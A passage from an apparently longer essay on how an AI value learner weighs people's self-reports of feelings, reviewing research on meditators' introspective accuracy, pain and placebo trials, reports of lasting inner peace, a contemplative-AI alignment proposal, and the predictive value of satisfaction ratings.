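The accessibility model suggests asking about things people can still feel or recall. This table lists questions by how much room they leave for belief, from least to most.

| Question | What people are likely to answer from |
|---|---|
| "How tense do you feel right now?" | The feeling itself |
| "How tense were you on the bus this morning?" | A memory of the ride, especially its worst moment and its end |
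| "How tense have you been over the past few months?" | Mostly beliefs about what they are like |
| "How good is your mental health in general?" | Those beliefs, plus what "mental health" means to people like them |

An assistant should ask about a particular feeling and avoid terms that people associate with a political or religious identity. Asking for comparisons with familiar events also helps. Redelmeier and colleagues had patients rank the colonoscopy against experiences such as an average visit to the dentist, so the result didn't depend only on how patients marked a ten-centimetre line. People's opinions of dentists vary too, but the assistant can ask about those separately.

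To find out whether something has changed, the assistant has to word its question the same way before and after. Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, discuss evidence that some apparent mistakes about future feelings come from a mismatch between questions. People predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. A football fan can correctly predict that he'll be miserable about a defeat and still report a good week when asked the general question.

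Questions about momentary feelings can't entirely replace the others. On a life satisfaction theory, Ruth's beliefs about her life are part of what the learner needs to know, so removing their influence would remove some of the evidence. If she wants help deciding whether to return to nursing, the assistant should ask both how tense she feels on ordinary afternoons and what she thinks of her life now.

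## Whether meditation makes reports more accurate

Ruth now meditates most evenings, so the designer of her assistant might ask whether the assistant should trust her reports more than it used to. Many forms of meditation consist largely of watching one's own sensations, thoughts and moods, and some people do this for thousands of hours. The scientist Francisco Varela started a research programme, neurophenomenology, that combines first-person descriptions with brain recordings. One hypothesis associated with it is that contemplatives (people with long practice in meditation or contemplative prayer) give reports that agree better with objective measurements than other people's do. Nobody can measure calm directly, so researchers have mostly tested this hypothesis on things they can check from outside, such as touch, heartbeats and wandering attention.

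### Touch and heartbeats

The best-known positive result is about touch. In *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012) had 38 people with between one and 15,000 hours of practice do a half-hour body scan, moving their attention slowly over the body. The participants then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in each of 20 places, compared with the others. The researchers checked these ratings against a ranking of how sensitive each place is, based on how close together two points on the skin can be before they feel like one and how much of the brain's touch area serves that part of the body.

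The ratings had an average correlation with the ranking of 0.44 among the nine most experienced people and −0.11 among the nine least experienced. On average, the experts felt most in their lips, thumbs and index fingers, while the novices felt most in their backs, abdomens and chests.

But Fox and colleagues never measured their participants' sense of touch. They took the ranking from earlier research on other people, which they acknowledge as their main limitation. Someone who has just sat still for half an hour may really feel her back more than her fingertips, and her truthful report would count as an error in this study. The experts may also have known what to expect, since Fox and colleagues say that the face and fingertips tend to feel vivid during a body scan and the back and legs dull. Hours spent on other kinds of meditation also predicted agreement with the ranking, which counts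 somewhat against this explanation. A better test would use Nisbett and Wilson's standard and ask people who have never meditated to guess which parts of the body are most sensitive. If their guesses matched the ranking as well as the experts' ratings did, the ratings would be poor evidence of self-observation.

Heartbeats allow a fairer test because researchers can record each person's heartbeat. *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* describes a study by Khalsa and colleagues of Tibetan and Kundalini meditators with more than 15 years of practice. The meditators judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeats. They did no better than people who didn't meditate, even when they could feel the pulse in their wrists. In *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation on interoceptive sensitivity*, neither long-term practitioners nor people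 who had taken a mindfulness course detected their heartbeats better than non-meditators. The 22 experienced meditators in *Psychophysiology of duration estimation in experienced mindfulness meditators and matched controls* were no better than the controls at perceiving their heartbeats or reproducing lengths of time.

One exception is a nine-month training programme, described in *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, whose participants improved at counting their heartbeats more than a control group did. The paper also notes, however, that meta-analyses have found no link between meditation and detecting heartbeats. This may be because most meditators don't practise listening to their hearts. If so, skill at watching the breath doesn't automatically carry over to other signals from the body.

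Emotions matter more for value learning than heartbeats do. *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity* cites a study in which long-term meditators watched emotional films, and their ratings of what they felt matched changes in their heart activity unusually well. Fox and colleagues mention the same kind of evidence but add that similar studies found unclear results or no difference. Even a good match would mostly be evidence that people had accurately reported how stirred up they were, since the heart can race with delight or with dread.

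Meditation may also change how readily people report a sensation. As its title indicates, the paper on response bias found such an effect in a touch-detection task. If meditation shifts Ruth's threshold for calling herself tense, as a calm self-image can, her assistant should be careful when comparing her answers from before and after she started meditating.

### Whether meditators know when their minds wander

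The evidence is better for reports about attention. For *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience* (2019), Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues spent a weekend teaching beginners to notice and name features of their experience, and asked them to practise at home. Weeks or months later, 25 of them took part in an experiment with 25 experts who each had more than 10,000 hours of practice. Both groups meditated while doing a simple visual task, and about every six minutes they rated how stable and clear their minds had been.

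When attention wanders, reaction times become more uneven. The beginners' ratings of stability had a correlation of about −0.25 with this unevenness, compared with −0.14 for their ratings of clarity. The difference matters because someone who only wanted to seem good at meditating would probably have raised both ratings together.

Abdoun and colleagues also gave the beginners a questionnaire meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. They then compared possible predictors of how well each beginner distinguished stability from clarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence for total hours of practice was 0.84 and the evidence for self-flattery was 0.23. This is somewhat reassuring, but Abdoun and colleagues accept that such questionnaires can't separate self-flattery from real virtues. Even a generally modest person may also pick up on the answers researchers expect in a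 particular experiment. For example, participants said their attention was broader during "open monitoring" than during "focused attention", and the names of the two practices suggest that answer.

The study can't show that training made the beginners' reports more accurate, because nobody tested them before the weekend. But Abdoun and colleagues estimate that beginners needed only 20 to 40 hours to distinguish stability from clarity as well as the experts did, which suggests a limit to what long practice adds.

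In *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training*, Zanesco, King and colleagues (2013) gave a tedious 32-minute attention task to 26 people at the start and end of a month-long silent retreat, and to 24 similar people who were not on retreat. By the end, the retreat group responded more steadily and reported better concentration. Those who reported larger gains in concentration also tended to gain more in steadiness, so their reports were at least partly right.

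After the month, how concentrated people felt explained 40% of the variation in steadiness across all participants, but the link was no stronger in the retreat group than in the comparison group. A month of near-constant practice seems to have improved people's concentration without detectably improving their knowledge of it. However, the comparison group had already meditated for about 1,800 hours on average, so Zanesco and colleagues can't rule out that both groups had become better observers long before the study.

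### Less pain in the answers than in the brain

Pain is closer to what a value learner needs to know, and meditators often say that it bothers them less. In *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, Wielgosz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned healthy people to an eight-week mindfulness course, a health course of the same length with equally enthusiastic teaching, or a waiting list. Before and after the eight weeks, 91 of them received bursts of painful heat in a scanner. They used the same two neuromarkers as in the Prodicaine study, one that tracks the signal from the painful stimulus and one meant to capture the person's own evaluation.

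This table gives the differences between the groups as effect sizes (d), with negative numbers meaning a larger fall in the group named first.

| Comparison | Marker of the pain signal | Marker of evaluation | Reported unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness and health course | −0.43 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mindfulness and waiting list | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Health course and waiting list | 0.07 | −0.37 | −0.44 |

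(The paper's abstract gives −0.37 for the comparison listed here as −0.01, but the detailed results support the smaller figure.)

People on the mindfulness course showed a weaker pain signal than people on the health course, yet the two groups reported almost the same relief. Wielgosz and colleagues suggest that the brain scans picked up a benefit of mindfulness that was missing from the reports. They may be right, but a hedonist would ask whether it benefited anyone. If both courses made the heat equally less unpleasant, the mindfulness group felt no better than the health group by the end of the course, despite its weaker signal. The result is also fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance and part of the gap came from a slight rise in the health group's signal.

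The same experiment included 30 long-term meditators, who showed the opposite mismatch. They rated the heat as much less unpleasant than people new to meditation did (d = −1.05) and somewhat less intense (d = −0.54), but neither marker differed reliably between the groups. Tougher skin is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because the researchers had adjusted the heat to each person's ratings beforehand and the meditators could tolerate about as much heat as everyone else.

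The meditators may have suffered less in a way that neither marker detects, or they may have described ordinary pain as experienced meditators learn to describe it. Meditators who had spent more time on retreats showed a weaker response in the marker of evaluation, which is slight evidence of a real change. The abstract gives this correlation as −0.65, but the test statistics imply about −0.41, and it was the only clear result among several similar comparisons with the markers. The correlation may also arise because people who find pain easier to bear are more likely to stay on retreats.

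*Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* describes a study by Zorn in which Buddhist practitioners rated pain as less unpleasant than novices did, but about as intense. This suggests that the practitioners weren't simply giving low numbers, since that would have lowered both ratings. But many meditators learn to separate a sensation from their reaction to it, so they would also know which rating is expected to fall.

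### Whether mindfulness works like a placebo

Riegner, Dean and colleagues reported in *Mindfulness-Meditation effects on fMRI Pain Signatures of Nociception, Negative Affect, and Placebo* that meditating lowered ratings of pain intensity by 32% and of unpleasantness by 40% in people who had had four 20-minute training sessions. NCCIH's *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain* summarised a fuller version of their work in 2024, which combined two trials with 115 participants. Participants learned mindfulness, received a placebo cream, listened to an audiobook, or learned a sham meditation that they believed was mindfulness but that left out the instruction to attend to the breath without judgement.

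Of the four, mindfulness lowered pain ratings the most, and only mindfulness weakened the marker of the pain signal and a third marker linked to negative emotion. The cream lowered the marker of evaluation, which mindfulness left unchanged. NCCIH, the US agency that funded the research, concludes that mindfulness does not act through the placebo effect.

The sham meditation makes that conclusion doubtful. It lowered pain ratings about as much as the cream did, but the marker of evaluation rose. So an inactive treatment can reduce reported pain without lowering that marker, and expectation may have contributed to mindfulness's effect even though the marker didn't fall. The weaker pain signal is better evidence that mindfulness had an effect beyond expectation, because placebos usually have little effect on that signal.

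Other researchers have found no such advantage. In a 2022 thesis, *The role of placebo effects in mindfulness-based analgesia*, Davies developed a sham that people found as credible as real mindfulness and expected to work as well. According to the thesis's abstract, mindfulness did no better than the sham on any measure of pain across three trials. Lopes, Sampaio and Tavares (2024), in *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo*, report one exception from the first trial, in which mindfulness reduced unpleasantness more than the sham did, though neither did better than no treatment.

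The second trial, *How do placebo effects contribute to mindfulness-based analgesia?* (2022), separated what people practised from what they thought they were practising. Its 153 healthy adults practised mindfulness, practised the sham or did nothing. Some people in each practice group were told they were learning mindfulness, and others were told it was a sham.

| | Told "mindfulness" | Told "sham" |
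|---|---|---|
| Practised mindfulness | Real practice, high expectations | Real practice, lower expectations |
| Practised the sham | Inactive practice, high expectations | Inactive practice, lower expectations |

All four groups did better than people who had no training, with no clear differences among them. The upper row should have done better than the lower one if the practice itself relieves pain, and the left-hand column better than the right if expectation does. But people who believed they had received mindfulness could tolerate more pain, whatever they had actually practised, and their expectations statistically accounted for this. This is weaker evidence for an effect of expectation than a difference between the columns would have been, because the researchers did not assign people their beliefs, and someone who notices her pain easing may conclude that she must have received mindfulness.

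The third trial, *Placebo effects contribute to brief online mindfulness interventions for chronic pain* (Davies, Colagiuri and colleagues, 2023), gave people with chronic pain a single 20-minute online session. Compared with an audiobook, mindfulness and two kinds of sham reduced unpleasantness equally.

The amount of training can't easily explain why these results differ from Riegner's, since participants in Davies's second trial had two hours of training and Riegner's had 80 minutes. Differences between the sham treatments are a more likely reason. Lopes and colleagues note that mindfulness tends to have a smaller advantage when the comparison treatment matches it more closely. None of these trials tested the effects of years of practice.

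Sham meditation also seems to work about as well as mindfulness for stress. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone-Delivered Mindfulness Intervention for Stress Reduction*, Sparacio, Davies and colleagues (2025) had 60 adults in Singapore listen to ten minutes of mindfulness or a sham on each of three days. Reported stress fell in both groups, and the data favoured no difference by about 33 to 1. Heart rate variability, a bodily measure related to stress, did not clearly differ between the groups either.

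Meditators do not always report the effects they were told to expect, though these trials might suggest that they do. In *Optimizing Expectations Leads to Enhanced Efficacy of a Mindfulness‐Based Intervention*, Salzmann, Euteneuer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 healthy people, mostly students, to three groups. One group did a 23-minute body scan after reading praise of its benefits, another did the same scan after reading a neutral description, and the third listened to an excerpt from *The Hobbit*. The praise promised a better mood, but the people who read it reported a larger drop in positive feelings (0.76 points on a five-point scale) than those who read the neutral description (0.32) or heard the story (0.23).

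Those people were clearly not just repeating what they had read. They may have been disappointed, or they may have become calmer, which could lower their scores on a questionnaire that mostly asks about energetic feelings such as enthusiasm. Praise went with a larger fall in reported stress among people who had expected little beforehand, and a smaller fall among those who had expected a lot. This was a small pilot study, and Salzmann and colleagues did not correct for its many comparisons. If the pattern holds up, though, a learner can't adjust for expectation by subtracting a fixed amount from every enthusiastic meditator's report.

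### Feeling more aware

People generally rate their own body awareness more highly after a mindfulness course, according to the paper on response bias. Zorn's practitioners also rated theirs higher than novices did. For heartbeats, at least, these ratings seem to rise faster than accuracy. But the questionnaires partly measure how often people pay attention to their bodies, and meditators may well do that more without detecting anything better. The questionnaires also don't measure how confident someone is in a particular report, so it remains unclear whether practice makes people overconfident in their reports of emotions.

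Abdoun and colleagues cite a study in which binge drinkers scored higher on a mindfulness questionnaire than people on a mindfulness retreat. One possible reason is that people who spend weeks watching their minds wander come to judge their own attention more strictly. A learner that used such scores to decide whose reports to trust might therefore give more weight to the drinkers' reports.

Ruth's meditation practice is a reason to give only slightly more weight to what she says about her attention, because people without intensive training also report their concentration fairly well. It is no reason to trust her more about her heart rate or about why she feels better. If she says that her knee hurts less since she began meditating, the sham trials give more reason to doubt that meditation caused the relief than to doubt the relief itself. After she has spent half an hour on a language exercise,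 her assistant could ask how focused she was and compare her answer with how evenly she responded. The assistant would learn more about Ruth's accuracy from a few weeks of these comparisons than from the number of hours she has meditated.

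## What reports of lasting inner peace are worth as evidence

The laboratory tests of meditators' accuracy mostly concern small things, such as heartbeats and wandering attention. Some people report a much larger change. They say their sense of being a separate self has faded, much of their worry has gone with it, and a deep peace has stayed with them for years. Different traditions call this awakening, enlightenment or union with God. A value learner can't ignore such reports, because if they are accurate, these people have found a way of living that feels very good in almost any circumstances.

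The largest study of such reports is Martin's *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (2020). Martin interviewed 319 adults, mostly for six to twelve hours each. Each participant had to have had the experience for at least a year and take part in a community that accepted their claim. He found the first participants through published writings and public documents, then asked them to suggest others. About 14% had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer.

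Participants said that life now felt fundamentally okay, although their circumstances generally hadn't improved. Their experiences otherwise varied, and Martin sorted most participants into four groups, which he calls locations. People in Location 1 still felt like individuals but had quieter minds. In Location 2, they no longer felt that there was someone inside doing the seeing and hearing. People in Location 3 described a single, nearly constant emotion that mixed joy, love and compassion. Those in Location 4 reported no emotions and no sense of making decisions, though one of them was building a strong career as a professor.

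The way Martin recruited people limits what their reports of peace can show. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) quotes a meditator who asked her teacher whether a distressing change in her sense of self was an enlightenment experience. The teacher said it wasn't, "because you were suffering too much." If many communities apply this test, nearly everyone they accept as awakened will report peace, regardless of how the same change affects everyone else.

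### The doctor who reported no stress

Martin also came across 17 people who had lost the experience, nine of them during an extremely stressful time. One woman lost it after five years, when her father had just died, her son was unlikely to survive an illness and her husband had left her. She said she had felt her usual calm until it vanished. After hearing several such stories, Martin began to watch for participants under similar strain, and three seemed stressed enough for a follow-up visit.

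One was a retired doctor in his sixties. Within about a week his father and then his sister had died, and he was dealing with a serious problem involving one of his children. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful and positive. Meanwhile, a second researcher took the doctor's girlfriend aside at the bar. She said he was sleeping badly, his appetite was off, his muscles were much tenser than normal and his mood was noticeably different. When Martin casually asked him about the same signs, he reported none of them, though he had the medical training to recognise them. Martin says the other two visits went the same way but gives no details.

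Some participants made the opposite mistake and underrated their memories. People in or near Location 4 often said that they had great difficulty recalling their own lives, yet Martin found that they could tell him a lot about their past. They did seem to forget one-off appointments, and many kept lists on doors and televisions and near toilets. But a wish to impress can't explain all of their errors, because these people reported a defect that they mostly didn't seem to have.

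All of this is informal evidence. Nobody measured the doctor's sleep or muscle tension, and Martin judged people's memories by talking with them, though a fluent story can still be wrong. The doctor's girlfriend knew about the deaths and may have expected to see stress, especially when a researcher was asking about it. The doctor was the project's first participant and had known Martin for over 20 years, so he may have found it awkward to admit to sleepless nights. But if his girlfriend was right, he was wrong about his sleep and appetite, which, unlike private feelings, someone close to him could observe.

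### Whether he was at peace

The doctor may have been at peace, just as he said, while his body reacted to the deaths without his noticing. Tense muscles don't have to feel bad. If so, a hedonist should count the peace in full and worry only about the doctor's health.

He may instead have been distressed without noticing it, much as the woman who claimed to have no thoughts had overlooked hers. Other participants' accounts make this more plausible. Many said that before their awakening they had constantly felt that something wasn't quite right, and for some the feeling was so subtle that they noticed it only when it stopped. They could still be overlooking some discontent in the same way.

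A third possibility is that he felt some of the strain but suffered less from it. In *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how this could work. In his example, a friend emails to say that she has news about her health. The email makes you anxious, and thinking that she may be seriously ill keeps you anxious. Most people then notice that they are anxious. They connect the anxiety with a self that has a body and feelings, so they expect to feel more of it, and the expectation helps to produce it.

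Byrnes thinks that awakening removes the idea of an inner self that is the ultimate source of what a person does, so noticing the anxiety no longer adds to it. The original worry can still continue for as long as the friend might be ill. This fits the reports of Martin's participants in Locations 1 and 2, who said they might still swear at a dangerous driver who cut them off but felt fine again within 2 to 90 seconds. However, Byrnes drew partly on Martin's paper, so the fit isn't an independent test of his explanation. He also says he has meditated for only a few hours in his life and has little confidence in his conclusions.

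The third possibility fits the drivers better than the doctor. Someone who feels tension but isn't troubled by it should be able to say that his muscles are tight. Byrnes's account might be extended to cover the doctor's case, because he also expects awakened people to have fewer thoughts about themselves, and a man who seldom thinks about himself may not notice that he is sleeping badly. If so, the same change that eased his suffering also made his reports of his own stress less reliable.

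Better questions could help distinguish these possibilities. Martin's team could have asked the doctor to record his sleep and any muscle tension each morning, compared his records with data from a sleep tracker, and only then asked whether he was at peace. If he noticed the bad nights and still felt peaceful, that would favour the third possibility. If he missed them, his report of peace would deserve less weight, though it could still be true.

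A learner doesn't need to settle whether a person's report of inner peace is accurate before it acts on their health. Byrnes points out that anxiety is useful because it forces people to attend to problems they would rather ignore. Someone with a looming illness who feels neither pain nor anxiety may never treat it. An assistant that hears "I'm at peace" should therefore still suggest a check-up if the person has started sleeping very badly.

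### Claims that go beyond the moment

The doctor was describing how he felt that week. People who report awakening often claim much more, and a value learner should weigh those larger claims separately.

| Claim | What it covers | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel at peace." | How the person feels now | Signs of distress in the body or behaviour, though none is decisive |
| "I no longer suffer." | Every moment since the change | A single bad afternoon |
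| "This reveals what is truly valuable." | What is good, perhaps for everyone | Equally confident people who disagree, or a good argument for another view |

People easily overstate the second claim. Many of Martin's participants said all their thoughts had gone. But when he asked how much their thoughts had decreased, they nearly always gave a figure between 80% and 95%, and they mainly meant thoughts about themselves. Likewise, people in Location 4 who reported no emotions could still report frustration. "I no longer suffer" may therefore mean "I suffer much less", which would still be a large improvement. An assistant can find out by asking when the person last felt bad.

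The claim is also a poor forecast. Most participants believed they could never lose the experience. When Martin mentioned people who had lost it, participants often replied that those people had probably never fully had it. They could dismiss any counterexample this way, so a learner shouldn't treat their confidence as evidence that the peace will last.

### When a tradition explains the feeling

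People's reports also depend on what their tradition has taught them to expect. Buddhists in Martin's study often spoke of spaciousness, while Christians spoke of union with God, Jesus or the Holy Spirit. People without a tradition to explain the change often wondered whether they had developed a mental disorder.

Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators and 32 experts about difficult experiences in meditation. One teacher in the Theravāda tradition called any hallucination "a *big* red flag", but a Zen teacher told a student that her hallucination was encouraging and that she should let it go. Several Theravāda teachers and practitioners saw a stage of terror as an inevitable part of progress. One Tibetan Buddhist practitioner had such severe flashbacks of childhood sexual abuse that she found it hard to continue. Another practitioner told her that the flashbacks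 were "just part of the purification", and she felt that her community didn't support her well.

If an assistant had asked this woman whether her practice was working, she might have said yes because her tradition counts flashbacks as progress. The assistant would have learned what she believed about her practice and missed how bad she felt. It should ask about her distress first and about progress later.

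However, teachers don't welcome all distress. One distinguished between a student who feels terror and stays seated and one who has to run out of the room. Another said that anyone who feels overwhelmed for days on end should leave the retreat. Lindahl and colleagues sought out people who had had difficulties, so the interviews can't show how often communities misread suffering as progress.

### What agreement across traditions would show

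A learner might try to avoid these influences by comparing reports from people with different beliefs. *The Elephant and the Blind* (Metzinger, 2024) presents more than 500 descriptions of "pure awareness", a state in which meditators are aware of consciousness itself and sometimes of nothing else. The descriptions came from an online survey with respondents in 57 countries, 1,403 of whom gave usable answers to 92 questions. Ease and peace were among the features these respondents rated most highly.

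Such descriptions suffer from theory contamination: people's theories about an experience affect how they report it. A meditator who has learned that pure awareness is the mind's natural state may call it natural for that reason. Metzinger accepts that this will happen, and that some participants may want to please the researchers or show that they know better. He hopes that a large and varied sample will counteract these effects, but it can't remove a bias that the participants share. About 44% of them practised Vipassanā and 35% practised Zen, both of which come from Buddhism, so people in different countries may have learned the same descriptions.

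The survey may also have introduced theories of its own. Participants rated the statement that pure awareness is the simplest kind of conscious experience they know. The median rating was 80 out of 100, and Metzinger takes this as support for his own view that pure awareness may be the simplest kind there is. But participants were responding to an idea he had given them. *Spirituality and Consciousness*, a discussion of his book, makes a similar criticism, that his starting premise significantly influenced the research.

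The survey's technical paper, *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, acknowledges that some people may have wanted to report impressive experiences. The researchers had asked participants for an episode they could remember particularly clearly, and several described rare and dramatic ones.

These reports are also retrospective, since Metzinger thinks trying to describe pure awareness while it lasts would destroy it. Critics have asked how anyone could remember a state that seems to involve neither memory nor a self. *Without birth, without death* answers that this kind of awareness is always present in experience and doesn't interfere with memory. That would solve the problem, but it assumes a theory of awareness that the reports are often meant to support.

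Research on lights that people see during meditation shows more clearly what agreement can establish. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* (Lindahl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2014) reports that nine of 28 meditators mentioned lights unprompted when asked open questions about their practice. One saw a white shape like the moon, and others saw coloured globes or little stars. A fifth-century Buddhist treatise lists similar sights, including a star, a cluster of gems and the disk of the moon. Buddhist texts often treat such lights as signs of progress in meditation.

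Some of these meditators knew the traditional descriptions, which may have shaped what they noticed or said. But people also see similar lights during sensory deprivation and with some visual disorders, which is good evidence that the meditators really saw something. It also suggests an ordinary cause, since sitting still in a quiet place reduces stimulation much as sensory deprivation does. The reports can be accurate about the lights without supporting traditional claims about what the lights mean.

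If people from traditions with little contact all reported lasting peace, that would be some evidence that such peace exists and doesn't depend on any one doctrine. The evidence would be stronger if those traditions didn't all expect holy people to be serene. The most useful witnesses would be people who didn't expect such peace, such as those in Martin's study who feared that they had a mental disorder. But by the time he met them, they had found communities that accepted their claims. It would be better to interview such people soon after the change, before anyone has explained it to them.

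Even if the reports agreed about the peace, we still wouldn't know what it means. A Christian who feels united with God and a Buddhist who concludes that there is no self may be having much the same experience, but that experience can't prove both interpretations.

### Whether peace reveals what is valuable

People who report awakening often feel certain that they have discovered a deeper truth. Metzinger has meditated twice a day for more than 47 years and takes these experiences seriously, but warns against inferring knowledge from a feeling of knowing, a mistake he calls the E-fallacy. In an earlier interview, *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), he explained that both knowing and certainty have a distinctive feel. When people have a sudden insight, they can't observe where it came from, so they can't judge from the feeling whether its source was reliable.

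Martin's interviews include good examples of people who felt certain without being reliable. Some people in Location 3 sensed God's presence or a consciousness in everything. When they moved to Location 4, they lost this sense but often felt even more certain that they had found the truth. They can't have been right about reality both times.

Participants also had trouble judging the value of different locations. They tended to regard their current one as ideal, even if they had argued for a different one before. Some did this even after moving forward and then back again. One Buddhist teacher insisted that a participant who reported no emotions was stuck in a temporary meditative state. He reconsidered after one of his own advanced students reported the same change, and later he experienced it himself.

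People who have tried two ways of living are normally well placed to compare them, but awakening may change the standards they use. Byrnes imagines brainwashing himself into caring only about paperclips, and says he would be delighted with the decision afterwards. He cites a writer whose meditation led to a "total psychotic break" but who was still very happy overall to have pursued awakening. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether awakening is a kind of brainwashing, and that approval in hindsight can't settle the question.

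People can also learn a belief through practice and experience it as a discovery. *Experimental Phenomenology as an Approach to the Study of Contemplative Practices* notes that some religious approaches use contemplation partly to acquire the religion's beliefs, sometimes under the name of "insight". If Ruth's teacher tells her every week that there is no self, and she eventually sees this for herself, her experience may show only that the teaching was effective.

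Experienced teachers are sometimes wary of such discoveries. According to *I was trying to save the world*, 10 of 33 meditation experts had encountered delusion-like beliefs among their students or clients. Six of the ten mentioned people who believed they had special knowledge, making this the most frequently mentioned belief. The experts mostly saw these beliefs as a reason to monitor the person closely or intervene. An insight about value can come with the same feeling of special knowledge, even if it isn't a delusion.

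A learner should still take these people's experience into account. They may know better than anyone else how good it feels to live without much worry, and a hedonist would want to know that. But they don't have the same authority on whether feeling good is all that matters. If the doctor really felt no grief for his father, a hedonist could be glad for him, while a desire theorist would ask whether he had wanted to grieve.

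### Building contemplative wisdom into AI

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to adopt what contemplatives have learned, because they worry that rules imposed from outside will fail to control very capable systems. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* proposes a "Contemplative AI" with four principles inspired by Buddhism built into the way it understands the world. Mindfulness means continuously monitoring its own processes and the consequences of its actions. Emptiness means treating goals, beliefs and values as approximate and dependent on context. Non-duality means loosening the boundary between self and other, and boundless care means unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings.

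In a pilot test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, responded more safely to hazardous requests in AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark, when prompted to reflect on these principles, particularly when the prompt combined them.

This is evidence that the prompts helped one model give safer answers, but not that contemplatives have discovered what is truly valuable, because an instruction can be useful even if the theory behind it is false. A prompt that told the model to slow down and think about who might get hurt could work just as well without mentioning emptiness. To test whether the contemplative ideas add anything, researchers would need to compare these prompts with a secular one of similar length that asked for the same care and self-checking.

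Martin's interviews also give some reason to doubt that the insights lead to the conduct the proposal expects. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that emptiness will prevent dogmatism, and that a system that understands interdependence will naturally prioritise everyone's well-being. But Martin's participants were often dogmatic about their own form of awakening. Their politics and hobbies hardly changed, and they usually didn't become environmentalists if they weren't already. These are casual observations about people, and AI systems may respond differently. Still, they suggest that boundless care would need its own training, since a sense of unity doesn't reliably produce it.

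For a value learner, emptiness is useful advice if it means not being too sure of its estimate of someone's values. Dewey's original approach already does this by weighing many possible sets of values. Boundless care, which the proposal connects with reducing suffering everywhere, is harder to adopt without favoring one theory of welfare. Laukkonen and his co-authors recommended against such favoring by AI systems in his later work on positive alignment. If Ruth's father died and she wanted to grieve for him, an assistant that aimed above all to reduce suffering might steer her towards the doctor's kind of peace, when it should first ask whether she wants it.

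## What is lost when reports are set aside

The designer of Ruth's assistant would lose information by ignoring what she says and relying instead on her behaviour, her heart rate or a doctor's opinion, even though reports can go wrong in many ways. Doctors have made some terrible mistakes by assuming that they knew better than their patients.

### Ratings that predict who will leave

Even a crude one-number answer helps predict what people will do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the UK and Australia for 20 to 34 years, giving about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in the UK. Kaiser and Oswald then checked who had moved house, separated, changed jobs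 or gone into hospital a year later.

In all three countries, less satisfied people were more likely to leave. Each extra point of satisfaction lowered the chance by roughly the same amount, though the trend curved slightly, most of all for separations in Britain. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job six out of seven had a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people only with themselves in other years, so it isn't just that gloomy people give low ratings and also move around more.

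In nine of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about people's circumstances, including income, employment, education and number of children. The margins were often tiny. For German homes, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the circumstances 8.9%, though the gap was wider for British jobs, at 4.4% and 2.0%. Circumstances predicted moving house in Australia better than the rating did.

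Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people seem able to sense and communicate a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) object that a number can predict something without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought probably predicts arthritis, since both are associated with age, but it isn't a measure of health.

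A nearly straight line on a graph of leaving against satisfaction ratings doesn't prove that the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose three people's true satisfaction is 1, 4 and 9, they give ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and their chances of leaving are 15%, 10% and 5%. The graph is straight, yet the steps in satisfaction are 3 and 5. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close to equal the steps are, instead of whether they are exactly equal.

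The Beach Boys example does less to undermine the modest claim that ratings carry information about how people find their jobs. Kaiser and Oswald adjusted for age, and changes in one person's rating still predicted what that person did. Some people may have given a low rating because they had already decided to leave. Their ratings would then be better evidence of what they wanted than of how they felt at work, but a value learner could use either. If it had watched only Ruth's behaviour, it would have seen her turn up for every shift until she resigned. With her ratings, it might have foreseen the resignation a year earlier.

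### Why brain scans can't simply overrule people

Kaiser and Oswald point out that anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain or the blood must first assume that people's reports of happiness mean something. The same applies to the pain neuromarkers, which researchers built using people's pain ratings. If those ratings were worthless, researchers would have no reason to think the markers had anything to do with how pain feels. A marker therefore can't show that reports in general are wrong.

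A marker of pain that was trained on people's reports can still count against a particular report. Researchers could train the marker on volunteers who feel strong heat and have no reason to misreport their pain, then use it with someone who might be exaggerating for a compensation claim. This isn't circular, because reports made in good conditions are used to check one made in bad conditions. But the marker may work differently in the claimant, perhaps because her pain has lasted for years.

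Skidelsky's comparison with early thermometers applies here too. Pedersen and colleagues ask how anyone could know that a rise from 30°F to 31°F is the same size as one from 44°F to 45°F, when checking would require a thermometer that people already trusted. Scientists solved this problem gradually by testing theories, instruments and practical results against one another.

A simple calculation shows how imperfect measures can check each other. Suppose a learner has Ruth's daily reports of her mood, a friend's ratings of how she seems, and a record of her sleep. All three partly reflect her mood, and for now suppose that their errors are unrelated. Then

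(correlation of reports with mood)² = (reports–friend × reports–sleep) ÷ friend–sleep

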